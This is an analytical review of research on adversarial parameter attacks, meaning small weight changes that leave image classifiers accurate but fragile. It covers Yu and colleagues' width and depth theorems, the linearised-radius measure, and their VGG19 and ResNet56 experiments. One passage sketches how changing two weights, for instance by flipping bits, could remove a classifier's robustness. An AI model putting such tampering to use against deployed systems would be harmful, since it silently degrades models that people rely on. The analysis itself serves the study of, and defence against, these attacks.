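Weights that the data do not constrain can make a network fragile even if nobody attacks those weights. Melamed and colleagues study a two-class classifier with one hidden layer, trained on inputs that lie exactly in a linear subspace. They train only the first layer. The gradient of the loss with respect to a hidden unit's weights is a weighted sum of training inputs, so training never changes the part of the weights orthogonal to the subspace, which keeps its random starting values.

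These leftovers provably give the trained network's gradient a large component orthogonal to the data. If k of the h hidden units are active at an input, and the data leave d of the n dimensions unused, this component has length at least √(kd/(2hn)) with high probability. With half the units active and half the dimensions unused, that is about 0.35 at any width. The weight attack of Theorem 4.2 acts in the same unused directions, but its effect grows with width because its changes all push the same way, while the random leftovers of many units largely cancel.

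As with the linearised radius, a large gradient doesn't prove that a nearby adversarial example exists. Melamed and colleagues therefore prove separately that moving along one direction, the same for all inputs, flips the label. Their theorem requires many more unused dimensions than hidden units, which they describe as a technical limitation of the proof. For MNIST images reduced to 32 dimensions, this allows at most three hidden units, so the theorem covers very narrow networks, whereas Yu and colleagues cover very wide ones.

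In experiments with three-layer networks, Melamed and colleagues reduced the first layer's starting weights and measured how far PGD had to move an input to change its label. Smaller starting weights increased this distance for attacks orthogonal to the data and for unrestricted attacks, but had almost no effect on attacks within the data's subspace. Weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, has a similar effect because it shrinks the untrained part at every step. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a penalty of 0.0005, 100,000 steps would shrink that part to less than 1% of its starting size. This would leave an attacker almost nothing to change if the budget is proportional to each weight, as in Yu and colleagues' experiments, but it does not help against an absolute budget, since adding 0.01 to a weight of zero is just as easy as adding it to a larger one.

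Montanari and Wu (2023), in *Adversarial examples in random neural networks with general activations*, prove that random networks have adversarial examples close to their inputs, with no restriction on width. *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (2022) extends this kind of result to trained networks whose weights stay within a distance of order 1/√h of their random starting values. So if trained weights were random enough to guarantee the conditions of the two existence theorems, the network would probably have small robustness radii from the start. An attacker would then have little robustness to remove, and the repaired corollary, with r₀ in place of a, would require a very small ε and therefore a very large width.

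The theorems matter most for networks trained to be robust, and for these we would have to check the conditions directly. This is feasible because the output weights are known and the active units are easy to count. *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (2019) proves that a sufficiently wide network can also reach a very low loss on attacked training inputs, so a wide network can have either robust or fragile weights. An existence proof does not show which of them training will find.

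Yu and colleagues nevertheless call adversarial parameters "inevitable" in this setting, partly because the network's scores change continuously with its weights. If θ_a are adversarial parameters, so are all weights within some small distance of them. The attack therefore still works after slight rounding, but the distance may be tiny, and the claim depends on the same conditions as the theorems.

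### The conference version and the L0 norm

These two theorems don't establish the "nearly perfect" adversarial parameters that Yu and colleagues claim in their 2023 abstract. Theorem 4.2 is too weak to do so for adversarial accuracy, because its guaranteed rate never exceeds 0.5. Either the conference paper has a stronger theorem, perhaps with a condition like the one on row lengths, or the claim uses a different measure of robustness. The abstract refers only to "reasonable conditions". The preprint doesn't show what changed, because Yu and colleagues never updated it after the first version of March 2022.

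The claim also covers the L0 norm, for which Yu and colleagues had only an algorithm in 2022. The algorithm swaps pairs of weights within a layer, so the layer keeps the same set of values and no weight becomes conspicuously large.

The significance of an L0 theorem depends on whether it also limits the size of each change. Without such a limit, a perfect attack on MNIST can take as few as two weight changes, because the border of the images is empty. Suppose a network takes raw pixel values, and the attacker changes the weight from an always-black pixel to one hidden unit to 20,000. Normal images are unaffected. Brightening the pixel by 0.1 adds 2,000 to the unit's input. If the unit's largest output weight exceeds its others by at least 0.01, the class with that weight gains at least 20 points on every other class, which is normally enough to give every image that label. To fool images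 that really belong to that class, the attacker changes one weight from a second black pixel to another unit that favours a different class.

Changing two weights therefore reduces adversarial accuracy to zero and leaves every normal score the same, at any width that provides two suitable units. Flipping the top exponent bit of two small positive weights would be enough, so the laser and row-hammer techniques that Zhao and colleagues describe could carry out the attack. But the attack would be easy to detect, since a weight of 20,000 stands out in any list of the network's largest weights. An L0 theorem that kept every weight within its usual range would be a much stronger result.

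## Existence proofs for deep networks

The two remaining existence theorems in Yu and colleagues' 2022 paper rely on depth instead of width. They guarantee an adversarial rate as close to 1 as desired, even for a whole distribution of inputs. But this rate uses a gradient-based robustness measure, so a high value doesn't by itself mean that the changed network fails on any nearby input.

The theorems cover ReLU networks with L hidden layers and no biases, in which every hidden layer has as many units as the input has values.

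According to Yu and colleagues, the results extend to networks with biases and with layers of different widths.

### A steeper margin of the same size

Theorem 4.3 is about one correctly labelled input x₀. It measures robustness by the squared linearised L2 radius, which is the squared margin divided by the squared length of the margin's gradient. The attacker keeps the margin fixed and makes the gradient longer.

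To do this, the attacker uses the toy classifier's trick in every layer at once, making the change to each unit's weights orthogonal to the values the unit receives at x₀. Each unit's output at x₀ then stays the same, so the scores, label and margin do not change there, but the network responds differently to modified inputs.

*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) uses in one of its proofs the fact that the output of a ReLU network without biases equals its gradient multiplied by the input. The margin has the same property. Since the margin at x₀ doesn't change, whatever the attacker adds to the margin's gradient there must be orthogonal to x₀.

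### Why the layers' contributions add

The gradient of the margin is a product with one factor per layer:

∇m(x₀) = w · D_L W_L · … · D_1 W_1.

W_l again holds the weights of layer l, w is the difference between the output weights of the correct class and those of a wrong class, and D_l sets the rows of inactive units to zero. The attacker adds Q_l to each W_l and perturbs w in the same way. Multiplying out the perturbed gradient gives the original gradient, one term for each layer in which only that layer changes, and many terms in which several layers change. These terms are vectors, so they could cancel.

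Lemma 6.2 shows that the attacker can avoid this by choosing signs. If Q_l is an allowed change, so is −Q_l. Take a product of just two numbers, 2 × 3, and let the attacker change the first by ±0.2 and the second by ±0.3. The four possible products are 7.26, 5.94, 5.94 and 4.86, and the average of their squares is

36.7236 = 36 + (0.2 × 3)² + (2 × 0.3)² + (0.2 × 0.3)².

The cross terms disappear from the average because each is positive as often as it is negative. At least one choice of signs must do as well as the average, and here the best one gives 52.7. The same calculation works for matrices, so some choice of signs makes the squared length of the gradient at least the original squared length plus the squared lengths of all the single-layer terms. The proof drops the terms with several changed layers, since these can only help the attacker.

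The proofs for wide networks give the new weights explicitly, but this lemma shows only that some choice of signs works. A network with 20 layers already has about a million possible choices.

### The guaranteed rate

Theorem 4.3 has four conditions at x₀, which bound the original gradient from above and each layer's contribution from below:

- The gradient of every class score has an L2 norm below g. (The paper writes √A.)
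- The output of every hidden unit has a gradient, with respect to the input, whose L2 norm is above b.
- Raising any hidden unit's output by a small amount changes the difference between any two scores at a rate above c.
- For each layer, let J_l be the table of its units' gradients, with one row per unit and one column per input value. Some column of J_l must make an angle between φ and 180° − φ with the layer's output.

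The angle matters because the attacker's perturbation must be orthogonal to the layer's output but should still respond to changes in the input. If all the columns of J_l pointed in the same direction as the output, no perturbation could do both.

Under these conditions, every hidden layer after the first can add at least (γ · b · c · sin φ)² to the squared length of the gradient. The original gradient of the margin is the difference between two score gradients, so its squared length is below 4g². The adversarial rate is therefore at least

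T / (4g² + T), with T = γ²[(L − 1)(b · c · sin φ)² + c² + (2b · sin φ)²].

The last two terms come from the first hidden layer and the output layer. Dropping them gives a sufficient depth. To leave at most a share ρ of the robustness measure, it is enough to have

L ≥ 1 + 4g²(1 − ρ) / (ρ(γ · b · c · sin φ)²).

With g = b = c = 1, sin φ = 0.5, γ = 0.01 and a target rate of 0.9, the squared length of the gradient is at most 4 and has to become ten times as large, so the layers must add 36. Each layer adds 0.005² = 0.000025, so the network needs 36/0.000025 = 1.44 million layers, compared with 19 in VGG19 and 56 in ResNet56. With 784 units in each layer, it would have about 885 billion weights.

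| Change to the example | Sufficient number of layers |
|---|---|
| none | 1.4 million |
| target rate of 0.5 | 160,000 |
| target rate of 0.99 | 16 million |
| γ = 0.1 | 14,000 |
| γ = 0.001 | 144 million |
| sin φ = 1 | 360,000 |
| c = 0.04 | 900 million |
| g = 10 | 144 million |

The depth grows with the square of g and with the inverse squares of γ, b, c and sin φ. A value of 0.04 for c is more realistic than 1, because it is the average difference between two output weights at a width of 784 if the weights are random with the usual standard deviation of 1/√784.

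A rate of 0.9 leaves a tenth of the squared radius, so the radius itself falls only to 32% of its original value. Reducing the radius to a tenth requires a rate of 0.99, and therefore 16 million layers.

### Most of the budget goes unused

These depths reflect the method of proof more than the vulnerability of networks. Yu and colleagues' proof changes the weights of only one unit in each hidden layer, although the L∞ budget lets the attacker change every weight by γ. The following estimate, which is not in their paper, supposes that half of the 784 units are active. The attacker can make the same change to all 392, reversing the sign for those that would raise the margin, so that the effects add up. Each layer's term then becomes 392 times as large. With the original constants, 11 layers are enough instead of 1.44 million.

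With c = 0.04, the same improvement reduces the required number of layers from 900 million to about 5,900. The proof also relies on only one of a unit's weights changing by the full γ. If nearly all the weights from active units change by that much, with signs that match the chosen column of J_l, and the column's entries are of similar size, the required number drops below ten.

A large increase in the gradient probably doesn't need great depth. Most of the increase in this improved version comes from width, because each extra active unit lengthens the term for its layer.

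### A distribution of inputs

Theorem 4.4 covers a distribution D of inputs and keeps the score of every normal input unchanged, so accuracy stays the same. (The printed statement refers to the network with one hidden layer, but the proof uses the deep one.) Its measure of robustness is

R(θ) = E[squared smallest margin] / E[squared length of the steepest margin gradient],

where mislabelled inputs count as zero in the numerator. The smallest margin and the steepest gradient can belong to different wrong classes.

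The conditions resemble those of Theorem 4.3 but allow exceptions. The bound c on the units' influence has to hold for more than a share α of the inputs. For more than a share β, any weighted combination of a layer's outputs must respond to some input value at a rate of at least d times its largest weight. At least a share s of each layer's units must be active on every normal input. The outputs of each layer on all normal inputs must also lie in a low-dimensional subspace, so that the attacker can find weight changes orthogonal to all of them. A sufficient depth is then

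L > 1 + 4g²(1 − ρ) / (ρ(γ · c · d)² · s · (α + β − 1)).

The factor α + β − 1 is the smallest possible share of inputs on which both bounds hold, so α and β must add up to more than 1. The factor s comes from the pigeonhole principle. If every input activates at least 30% of the units, some unit is active on at least 30% of the inputs. With g = c = d = 1, γ = 0.01, s = 0.3, α = β = 0.9 and a target rate of 0.9, the condition gives 1.5 million layers.

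Dividing one average by another makes this measure very sensitive to a few inputs with large gradients. Suppose 100 inputs all have a margin of 1 and a gradient of length 1, so R is 1. A weight change then raises the gradient length to 100 on one input and leaves the other 99 unchanged. The average squared gradient becomes about 101, R falls to 0.0099, and the adversarial rate is 0.99. But the average linearised radius falls only from 1 to 0.9901. Even if every linearised radius were exact, adversarial accuracy could have fallen by at most one percentage point.

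Yu and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem in Remark 4.7, where they say they cannot yet prove the result for the average linearised radius. They rely on experiments for that measure. The difficulty is more than a missing step in the proof. If all inputs have the same margin, R is at most the average squared linearised radius, because the average of 1/z is at least 1 divided by the average of z for any positive z. A tiny R therefore puts no upper limit on the average radius.

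The depth theorems are the only ones in the 2022 paper that give a rate near 1 for a whole distribution. If the "nearly perfect" adversarial parameters in Yu and colleagues' 2023 abstract come from a later version of Theorem 4.4, the claim is about this rate, not adversarial accuracy.

### From a steep gradient to a failing input

Yu and colleagues conclude that in a sufficiently deep network, an attacker can make the robustness measure "as small as possible". In Theorem 4.3, this means the attacker can make the linearised radius at x₀ smaller than any chosen positive number. The changed network may still not mislabel anything within a fixed input budget ε, because a steep slope at x₀ may level off before the margin reaches zero. This happened in the first of the two small networks used to test the linearised radius.

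The conclusion would follow if the linear region around x₀ also contained the whole ball whose radius is the linearised radius. The linearised radius would then be exact, so once it dropped below ε, there would be a failing input within ε of x₀. Adversarial accuracy falls only if this happens for many of the inputs that were robust before. Theorem 4.4 would need a further step, because its ratio can be tiny while most linearised radii are unchanged.

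In ordinary networks the premise almost never holds. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* gives the share of test images whose linear region reaches far enough in the L2 norm:

| Dataset and network | Ordinary training | Training for large linear regions |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, one hidden layer | 1.12% | 99.97% |
| Traffic signs, ten hidden layers | 0.14% | 94.86% |
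| Fashion-MNIST, one hidden layer | 0.37% | 11.22% |
| Fashion-MNIST, ten hidden layers | 0.04% | 9.90% |
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 0.02% | 0.20% |
| MNIST, ten hidden layers | 0.02% | 0.06% |

For convolutional networks the share was zero on all three datasets after ordinary training, and at most 0.09% after the special training.

The premise must also hold for the changed weights, and the attack can make this harder. A hidden unit switches on or off at a distance from x₀ of roughly the size of its pre-activation divided by the norm of the pre-activation's gradient. The attack leaves the pre-activation at x₀ unchanged but can increase its gradient, as it does for the margin. The edges of the linear region may therefore move closer to x₀ as the linearised radius shrinks.

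Bartlett and colleagues point out that the gradient only has to stay nearly constant, which is a weaker premise because many units can still switch. For example, if the gradient within twice the linearised radius of x₀ differs from the gradient at x₀ by at most half the latter's length, moving in a straight line against the gradient at x₀ lowers the margin at least half as fast as in the linear approximation. It therefore reaches a failing input within twice the linearised radius.

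Small trained networks provide some evidence for this. *Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning* (2019) followed the output of ReLU networks along the gradient from 200 test points and compared where it reached zero with the linear prediction. The prediction was typically accurate even for a network with 938 parameters, and it improved with size up to 6.4 million parameters. But all the points lay between the network's own decision boundary and that of an averaged network, so many were probably close to the boundary, where a linear prediction only has to hold over a short distance. The paper also tested only networks whose weights had not been tampered with.

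### When very deep networks have steep gradients and no failing inputs

Bartlett and colleagues study random networks of almost the same form as those in Theorems 4.3 and 4.4, with a single output whose sign gives the label. For a fixed depth, they prove that the gradient stays nearly constant over a fairly large ball around a given input if the narrowest layer is not too narrow compared with the widest. A small step along the gradient then flips the label with high probability. The step's length is of order 1/√d relative to the length of the input, where d is the number of input values. In these networks, a small linearised radius therefore indicates a nearby failing input.

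They also prove that this fails for very deep networks. If the number of layers is at least d³ and the width of each layer is much larger still, then with probability at least 0.9 the output is nearly the same for all inputs of equal length and has the same sign for all nonzero inputs, so the network gives them all the same label.

Combined with a step from Bartlett and colleagues' other proof, this gives a counterexample to the idea that a small linearised radius is enough, although they don't draw that conclusion. For a fixed input, the gradient of a random network points in a uniformly random direction, whatever the depth. The output is the gradient times the input, so the linearised radius is the input's length times the size of the cosine of the angle between gradient and input. For an input with d values, that cosine is typically about 1/√d in size, so with 10,000 values the linearised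 radius would be about 1% of the input's length. Yet no change short of setting the whole input to zero affects the label. The gradient is steep at each point, but it must change direction so often that the output hardly varies.

Nobody could build such a network, since 10,000 input values would require a trillion layers. But Yu and colleagues' theorem also depends on making the depth as large as necessary, and this gap between the two radii is proved to occur in very deep networks.

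### Whether the conditions can hold

The checks in the rest of this section are likewise independent of Yu and colleagues, who do not test their conditions for deep networks.

The second condition of Theorem 4.3 requires every hidden unit to be active at x₀, because an inactive unit outputs zero for all inputs close enough to x₀, so its gradient is zero and cannot be longer than b. In a random network with 784 units per layer, the probability that all units in a given layer are active is 2⁻⁷⁸⁴. Training doesn't help, since Douglas and Yu (2018), in *Why ReLU Units Sometimes Die*, simulated variants of two popular convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and found that units in layers without skip connections (which add a layer's input to its output) were generally active less than half the time. Activity also tended to decrease towards the output.

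The proof needs much less. It uses the condition only to show that one column of J_l, the one at a suitable angle to the layer's output, is longer than b. Long rows guarantee that some column is long, but not necessarily that one. Assuming directly that the chosen column is longer than b fixes the proof and allows inactive units. Similarly, the proof needs only one active unit per layer, not all of them, to have an influence on the margin greater than c.

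The proof also assumes that layers are much wider than the network is deep, which would rule out the 784-unit network with 1.44 million layers. This assumption seems unnecessary, because each unit's weights only have to change in a direction orthogonal to one vector, and such a direction exists whenever a layer has at least two units.

Theorem 4.4 is harder to repair. Its condition on β covers every combination of a layer's outputs, including single units, so each unit must be active on more than a share β of the inputs. The condition fails if even one unit never activates. Here too the proof needs only the combinations that the attacker uses, but these must be orthogonal to the layer's outputs on all normal inputs, and ReLU makes such combinations scarce. For example, if the inputs are single numbers t and two units compute ReLU(t) and ReLU(−t), the outputs are (t, 0) for positive t and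 (0, −t) for negative t. These outputs span both dimensions of the layer, although the inputs are one-dimensional. Hidden-layer outputs may therefore span every direction even on a dataset like MNIST, whose images leave some directions unused.

A layer can also have unused directions simply because some of its units are never active on normal inputs. Changing the weights from those units affects neither the scores nor the gradients on those inputs, so it adds nothing to the theorem's guarantee. The change could still be an attack if a modified input activates the units, but the linearised radius would not detect it.

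### Whether the constants can stay fixed

A depth condition is useful only if g, b, c and φ stay about the same as layers are added. In a random network of fixed width, they must eventually change. A layer with N units is entirely inactive at a given input with probability 2⁻ᴺ, and *Probabilistic bounds on neuron death in deep rectifier networks* (2020) notes that one dead layer makes the whole network dead. *Farkas layers* (2019) cites a proof that the probability of a network being "born dead" approaches one as the number of layers grows. *Collapse of Deep and Narrow Neural Nets* (2018) uses the expression 1 − (1 − 2⁻ᴺ)ᴸ, where L is the number of layers, to set a safe limit on depth. For 1.44 million layers, this expression is about 75% at a width of 20 but practically zero at a width of 784.

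The angle φ becomes a problem much sooner. Bartlett and colleagues show that the gradient of a random network at a fixed input behaves like a product of random matrices in which each row is set to zero with probability one half. Multiplying many such matrices turns almost all vectors towards the same direction, so the columns of J_l line up with the layer's output and sin φ approaches zero. By a rough estimate, sin φ shrinks by a factor of e for every n layers, where n is the width. At a width of 784, all the layers together contribute about as much as 392 layers would if φ were a right angle, so the millionth layer adds practically nothing.

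Making the network wider as it gets deeper keeps the angle from closing, but it also shrinks c, because one unit's influence on the margin in a random network at the usual scale is proportional to 1/√n. If the width n grows in proportion to the depth L, then L · c² stays constant, so the guaranteed rate doesn't change with depth. Changing the weights of all active units avoids this problem, because their combined influence grows with √n.

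Trained weights are not random, and training might keep all four constants in a useful range. One could check this for a particular network by computing each constant from the gradients at x₀. But networks with hundreds of layers normally have skip connections, which the networks in these theorems lack.

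## What the two measures showed on trained image classifiers

The existence proofs do little to help an attacker find adversarial parameters in a network of ordinary size. In 2022 Yu and colleagues searched for such parameters in VGG19 and ResNet56, the two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers whose robustness ranking depended on the measure. VGG19 is a plain stack of layers, while ResNet56 has skip connections. Both networks had adversarial accuracies at 8/255 that were about the best then available for their architectures.

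### The search

The attacker needs some correctly labelled images, and Yu and colleagues used 500. Their search first changes the weights to raise the loss on PGD-modified versions of the images, which destroys robustness but may also reduce accuracy. It then lowers the ratio of the loss on the unmodified images to the loss on the modified ones, which recovers accuracy while keeping robustness low.

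In the main experiments, the limit on each weight's change ranged from 2% to 10% of the weight's size. The search could also alter the batch normalisation layers, which rescale each unit's output using statistics collected during training.

A second variant, meant for the L0 norm, left those layers unchanged and swapped pairs of entries within several weight matrices. The number of pairs was 1% of the matrix's entries, so about 2% of the entries moved. For VGG19, the variant swapped at least 400 pairs per matrix, which could move 46% of the weights in the small first layer, which has only 1,728.

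### Close agreement on VGG19

| Change to VGG19 | Accuracy | Adversarial accuracy | Rate | Average linearised radius | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 80% | 45% | | 0.0770 | |
| up to 2% of each weight | 78% | 38% | 0.15 | 0.0667 | 0.13 |
| up to 4% | 77% | 30% | 0.32 | 0.0481 | 0.36 |
| up to 6% | 76% | 22% | 0.49 | 0.0372 | 0.49 |
| up to 8% | 76% | 10% | 0.74 | 0.0195 | 0.71 |
| up to 10% | 77% | 8% | 0.79 | 0.0143 | 0.78 |
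| exchanges in 8 matrices | 72% | 27% | 0.36 | 0.0441 | 0.38 |
| exchanges in 12 matrices | 76% | 24% | 0.44 | 0.0443 | 0.40 |
| exchanges in 16 matrices | 74% | 22% | 0.47 | 0.0404 | 0.44 |

The two rates never differed by more than 0.04. With a weight budget of 10%, VGG19 lost more than four fifths of its robustness by either measure but only 3 points of accuracy. The search never used the linearised radius, so the method did not guarantee this agreement. As failing inputs came closer, the margins at the unmodified images also became steeper relative to their size.

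The damage also carried over to images that the search had not used. The search used 500 images that the unchanged network labelled correctly, so the network's 80% accuracy in the table must have been measured on a different set. An attacker therefore needs at most 500 images, 1% of the number in CIFAR-10's training set.

Both PGD figures are upper bounds, but this matters little here because the rate would be at least 0.77 even if VGG19's true starting value were 40%.

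Yu and colleagues' description of VGG19 as "approximately safe" against these attacks at budgets up to 2% seems too generous. Adversarial accuracy fell by 7 points at those budgets, and the search for harmful weights may have missed worse ones within the same budget.

### Disagreement on ResNet56

| Change to ResNet56 | Accuracy | Adversarial accuracy | Rate | Average linearised radius | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
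| none | 83% | 49% | | 0.0194 | |
| up to 2% of each weight | 84% | 39% | 0.20 | 0.0151 | 0.22 |
| up to 4% | 85% | 27% | 0.45 | 0.0127 | 0.35 |
| up to 6% | 86% | 14% | 0.72 | 0.0092 | 0.53 |
| up to 8% | 87% | 6% | 0.87 | 0.0064 | 0.67 |
| up to 10% | 87% | 1% | 0.98 | 0.0044 | 0.77 |
| exchanges in 10 matrices | 80% | 26% | 0.45 | 0.0193 | 0 |
| exchanges in 20 matrices | 78% | 18% | 0.59 | 0.0187 | 0.03 |
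| exchanges in 30 matrices | 72% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.0125 | 0.33 |

When every weight could change, ResNet56 lost its robustness but became more accurate on ordinary test images. Adversarial training usually lowers this accuracy somewhat, so weight changes that undo the training can restore some of it. A user who compared the original and tampered networks on those images would prefer the tampered one.

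The gap between the two rates grew with the weight budget. At a budget of 10%, the rate was 0.98 for adversarial accuracy and 0.77 for the radius, and the average linearised radius was still 1.1 grey levels, or 23% of its starting value. This gap could occur even with exact radii, because adversarial accuracy can reach zero while the mean radius is still positive.

The gap for the exchanges is harder to explain. Exchanges in ten matrices cut adversarial accuracy from 49% to 26%, but the average linearised radius fell only from 0.0194 to 0.0193. Anyone monitoring only the radius would have concluded that almost nothing had changed. Yu and colleagues describe the ResNet56 results as similar to those for VGG19, where they call the two rates very close, but the rates clearly differ for the exchanges.

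Exchanges in thirty matrices lowered the linearised radius, with a published rate of 0.33 (the paper's formula gives 0.31), but they also reduced accuracy to 72%, below the floor of 90% of starting accuracy. VGG19 also had 72% accuracy after exchanges in eight matrices, but it met the floor because its starting accuracy was lower.

### What the linearised radius may have missed

If ResNet56's linearised radii were exact, the exchanges in ten matrices would have lowered the share of images with a radius of at least 8 grey levels by 23 points, but the average radius by only 0.0001. If no other radius had changed, the images that dropped below the threshold would have lost about a tenth of a grey level each. It is hard to believe that nearly a quarter of the images were so close to the threshold. Accuracy also fell by 3 points, and each newly mislabelled image lost its whole radius. So either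 many other radii grew just enough to compensate, or the linearised radius missed most of the damage.

The second explanation fits how the search works. The search raises the loss on modified images, and its objective does not reward a steeper slope at the unmodified ones. It can succeed by making the margin fall sharply a few grey levels away from the image, as the margin did in the earlier one-input network after an initial flat stretch.

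Catastrophic overfitting is a known failure of this kind in adversarial training. A network trained against a single-step attack suddenly loses its robustness to PGD but still withstands the single-step attack. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) cites the observation that affected networks become highly distorted, and lists methods that counter this by keeping the network more linear near its inputs.

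Outliers may also have contributed. If the exchanges flattened the margin at a few images, the very large linearised radii there could have offset a fall in the radius at all the other images. The median would help to settle this, but Yu and colleagues report only averages.

The batch normalisation layers are another possible cause, since the search could change them in the main experiments but not in the exchanges. Running the main attack with those layers fixed would test this. None of these explanations accounts for the result on VGG19, where the same kind of exchange lowered both measures by similar amounts.

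### Comparing two untouched networks

Before any weights were perturbed, VGG19's average linearised radius was four times ResNet56's, even though VGG19 had lower adversarial accuracy. Either a minority of VGG19's images have very large true radii, which raise the average, or linearisation overstates the radii.

The single-image experiments in the same paper suggest that the linearised radius overstates the true radius. VGG19 labels 35% of images correctly but fails on them under PGD. If its linearised radii were exact, each of these images would have a radius below 0.031 (8 grey levels), and together they would contribute at most 0.011 to the average of 0.0770. The 45% that survive PGD would have to contribute the remaining 0.066, so their average radius would have to be about 0.147, or 37 grey levels. But Yu and colleagues measured 100 images that survived PGD and found an average linearised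 radius of only 0.078. Unless those 100 images were untypical, a large part of VGG19's average comes from images that actually fail within 8 grey levels.

The ResNet56 figures are also inconsistent. Its 100 surviving images had an average linearised radius of 0.057. If survivors make up 49% of the test set, they alone should contribute 0.028 to the network's average, more than the published 0.0194. The sample may again be untypical, or the two averages may have been calculated slightly differently. On these images, VGG19's advantage is 1.4 to 1 instead of 4 to 1.

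A difference in units could also produce a factor of four. Many CIFAR-10 networks divide each pixel by the dataset's standard deviation, about 0.25, before the first layer. A gradient computed after that step is a quarter of the gradient with respect to the original pixels, so the linearised radius is four times too large. This is only a guess, and it would not explain the smaller gap on the surviving images.

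The average linearised radius is unreliable for comparing networks. VGG19 with a weight budget of 8% and ResNet56 with no change have almost the same average, 0.0195 and 0.0194, but their adversarial accuracies are 10% and 49%.

Adversarial accuracy also depends on training settings, which weakens the comparison. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2020) compares two published sets of settings that differ slightly in weight decay, the starting point of PGD and the handling of batch normalisation. These differences alone shifted adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 5 points, so ResNet56's 4-point lead may come from its training rather than its architecture.

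### One image or one class at a time

Yu and colleagues also computed a separate weight change for each of the 100 surviving images, aiming to make that image fragile. With a budget of only 2%, every image kept its correct label but failed under PGD on both networks. The average linearised radius fell from 0.078 to 0.016 on VGG19, a 79% drop, and from 0.057 to 0.008 on ResNet56, an 86% drop. Raising the budget to 10% lowered the average radius to 0.005 on VGG19 but left it at 0.008 on ResNet56.

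For these images, the conclusion of the one-image theorem held even in networks that do not satisfy its assumptions. Attacking one image was also much easier than attacking VGG19 as a whole, where the same 2% budget gave a rate of only 0.15. But a one-image attack does not have to preserve accuracy on other images.

The direct attack, which targets one class's accuracy instead of its robustness, also needed a small budget. The targeted class was class 0, which is aeroplanes in CIFAR-10.

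| Weight budget | VGG19, aeroplanes | VGG19, other classes | Rate | ResNet56, aeroplanes | ResNet56, other classes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 11% | 77% | 0.65 | 52% | 82% | 0.38 |
| 4% | 3% | 78% | 0.83 | 35% | 81% | 0.57 |
| 6% | 1% | 79% | 0.92 | 10% | 81% | 0.83 |
| 8% | 1% | 80% | 0.95 | 4% | 81% | 0.90 |
| 10% | 1% | 80% | 0.99 | 1% | 80% | 0.93 |

The percentages in the table are accuracies on unmodified images. The other classes also kept most of their adversarial accuracy. On VGG19, that adversarial accuracy was 35% at the smallest budget and 45% at the largest, so a larger budget helped the attacker repair the side effects. Yu and colleagues conclude that such weights are much easier to find than ordinary adversarial parameters.

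They are also much easier to notice. Aeroplanes are a tenth of the test set, so misclassifying nearly all of them while the other classes stay at 80% gives an overall accuracy of about 72%, which is VGG19's floor. A user who checked accuracy by class would see the problem immediately. The rate of 0.99 here and the 0.79 for the attack on robustness measure different kinds of success, and the higher rate doesn't mean the attack is stealthier.

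### Deeper and wider networks

Yu and colleagues tested how network size affects the attack by adding layers to VGG19 or widening its existing ones, then attacking each version at weight budgets of 2% and 4%. Before the attack, the versions had adversarial accuracies between 41% and 47% and average linearised radii between 0.0750 and 0.0817.

| Version of VGG19 | Rate by adversarial accuracy, 2% | Same, 4% | Rate by linearised radius, 2% | Same, 4% |
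|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| 8 more layers | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| 16 more layers | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| 24 more layers | 0.28 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| 32 more layers | 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 1.25 times the width | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| 1.5 times | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| 2 times | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.32 |
| 2.5 times | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.35 |

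Deeper networks were more vulnerable by both measures. At a weight budget of 4%, adversarial accuracy fell from 45 to 30 points in the original network and from 44 to 19 in the deepest version. However, adding eight layers made the attack slightly weaker in three of the four columns. Differences of a few hundredths between versions are probably training noise, but the difference between 0.15 and 0.34 is too large to dismiss as noise.

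Yu and colleagues say this validates their theorems on depth. It supports the predicted direction but hardly tests the theorems themselves. With the constants used earlier to illustrate Theorem 4.3 and an absolute weight budget of 0.04, a network with 50 hidden layers has a guaranteed rate of less than 0.01, whereas the search achieved about 0.5. Most of that rate must come from something other than the mechanism in the proof, which changes one unit per hidden layer.

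Widening the layers made almost no difference. Making them 2.5 times as wide gives most of them about six times as many weights, so the benefit of depth can't come only from having more weights to change. Yu and colleagues suggest that wide layers contain many redundant units, so the extra weights give the search few useful new directions.

This result is consistent with the theorems on width, which concern networks with one hidden layer. Their guarantees began at about 13,000 units in the examples above, while VGG19's widest convolutional layers have 512 channels, or 1,280 after widening. The result fits less well with the estimate that width should greatly help an attacker who changes all the active units in a deep network. The proportional budget explains part of this discrepancy, because weights in wider layers are usually smaller and so are allowed to change less. The search may also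 have failed to coordinate changes to so many units.

### The 2023 tests and later defences

The 2022 results come from one training method and one attack on the inputs. In the 2023 conference version, Yu and colleagues report high-quality adversarial parameters for commonly used networks trained with various robust training methods. They tested the changed networks with various attacks and found that robustness decreased significantly. The range of training methods helps show that the weakness is not specific to ordinary adversarial training. The extra attacks mainly help to check the starting robustness, which PGD alone may overstate.

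Nobody seems to have published an independent replication. The closest follow-up is a student project by Szász (2024), in *Parameter Robustness of Neural Networks*, which tries to prevent the attack during training. It chooses weights θ to minimise the worst loss over both kinds of change at once:

minimise over θ the max over ‖θ′ − θ‖ ≤ γ and ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of L(θ′, x′, y).

Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training maximizes the loss only over inputs. Szász bounds the worst case rather than searching for it, using interval arithmetic to track the lowest and highest value each unit could output. These intervals widen from layer to layer, so the project also tried narrowing the allowed weight changes. On a small CIFAR-10 network, the version with narrowing improved accuracy and adversarial accuracy, while the version without it improved resistance to the adversarial parameter attack. A user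 might therefore have to choose between these benefits, and the slides give no figures for either.

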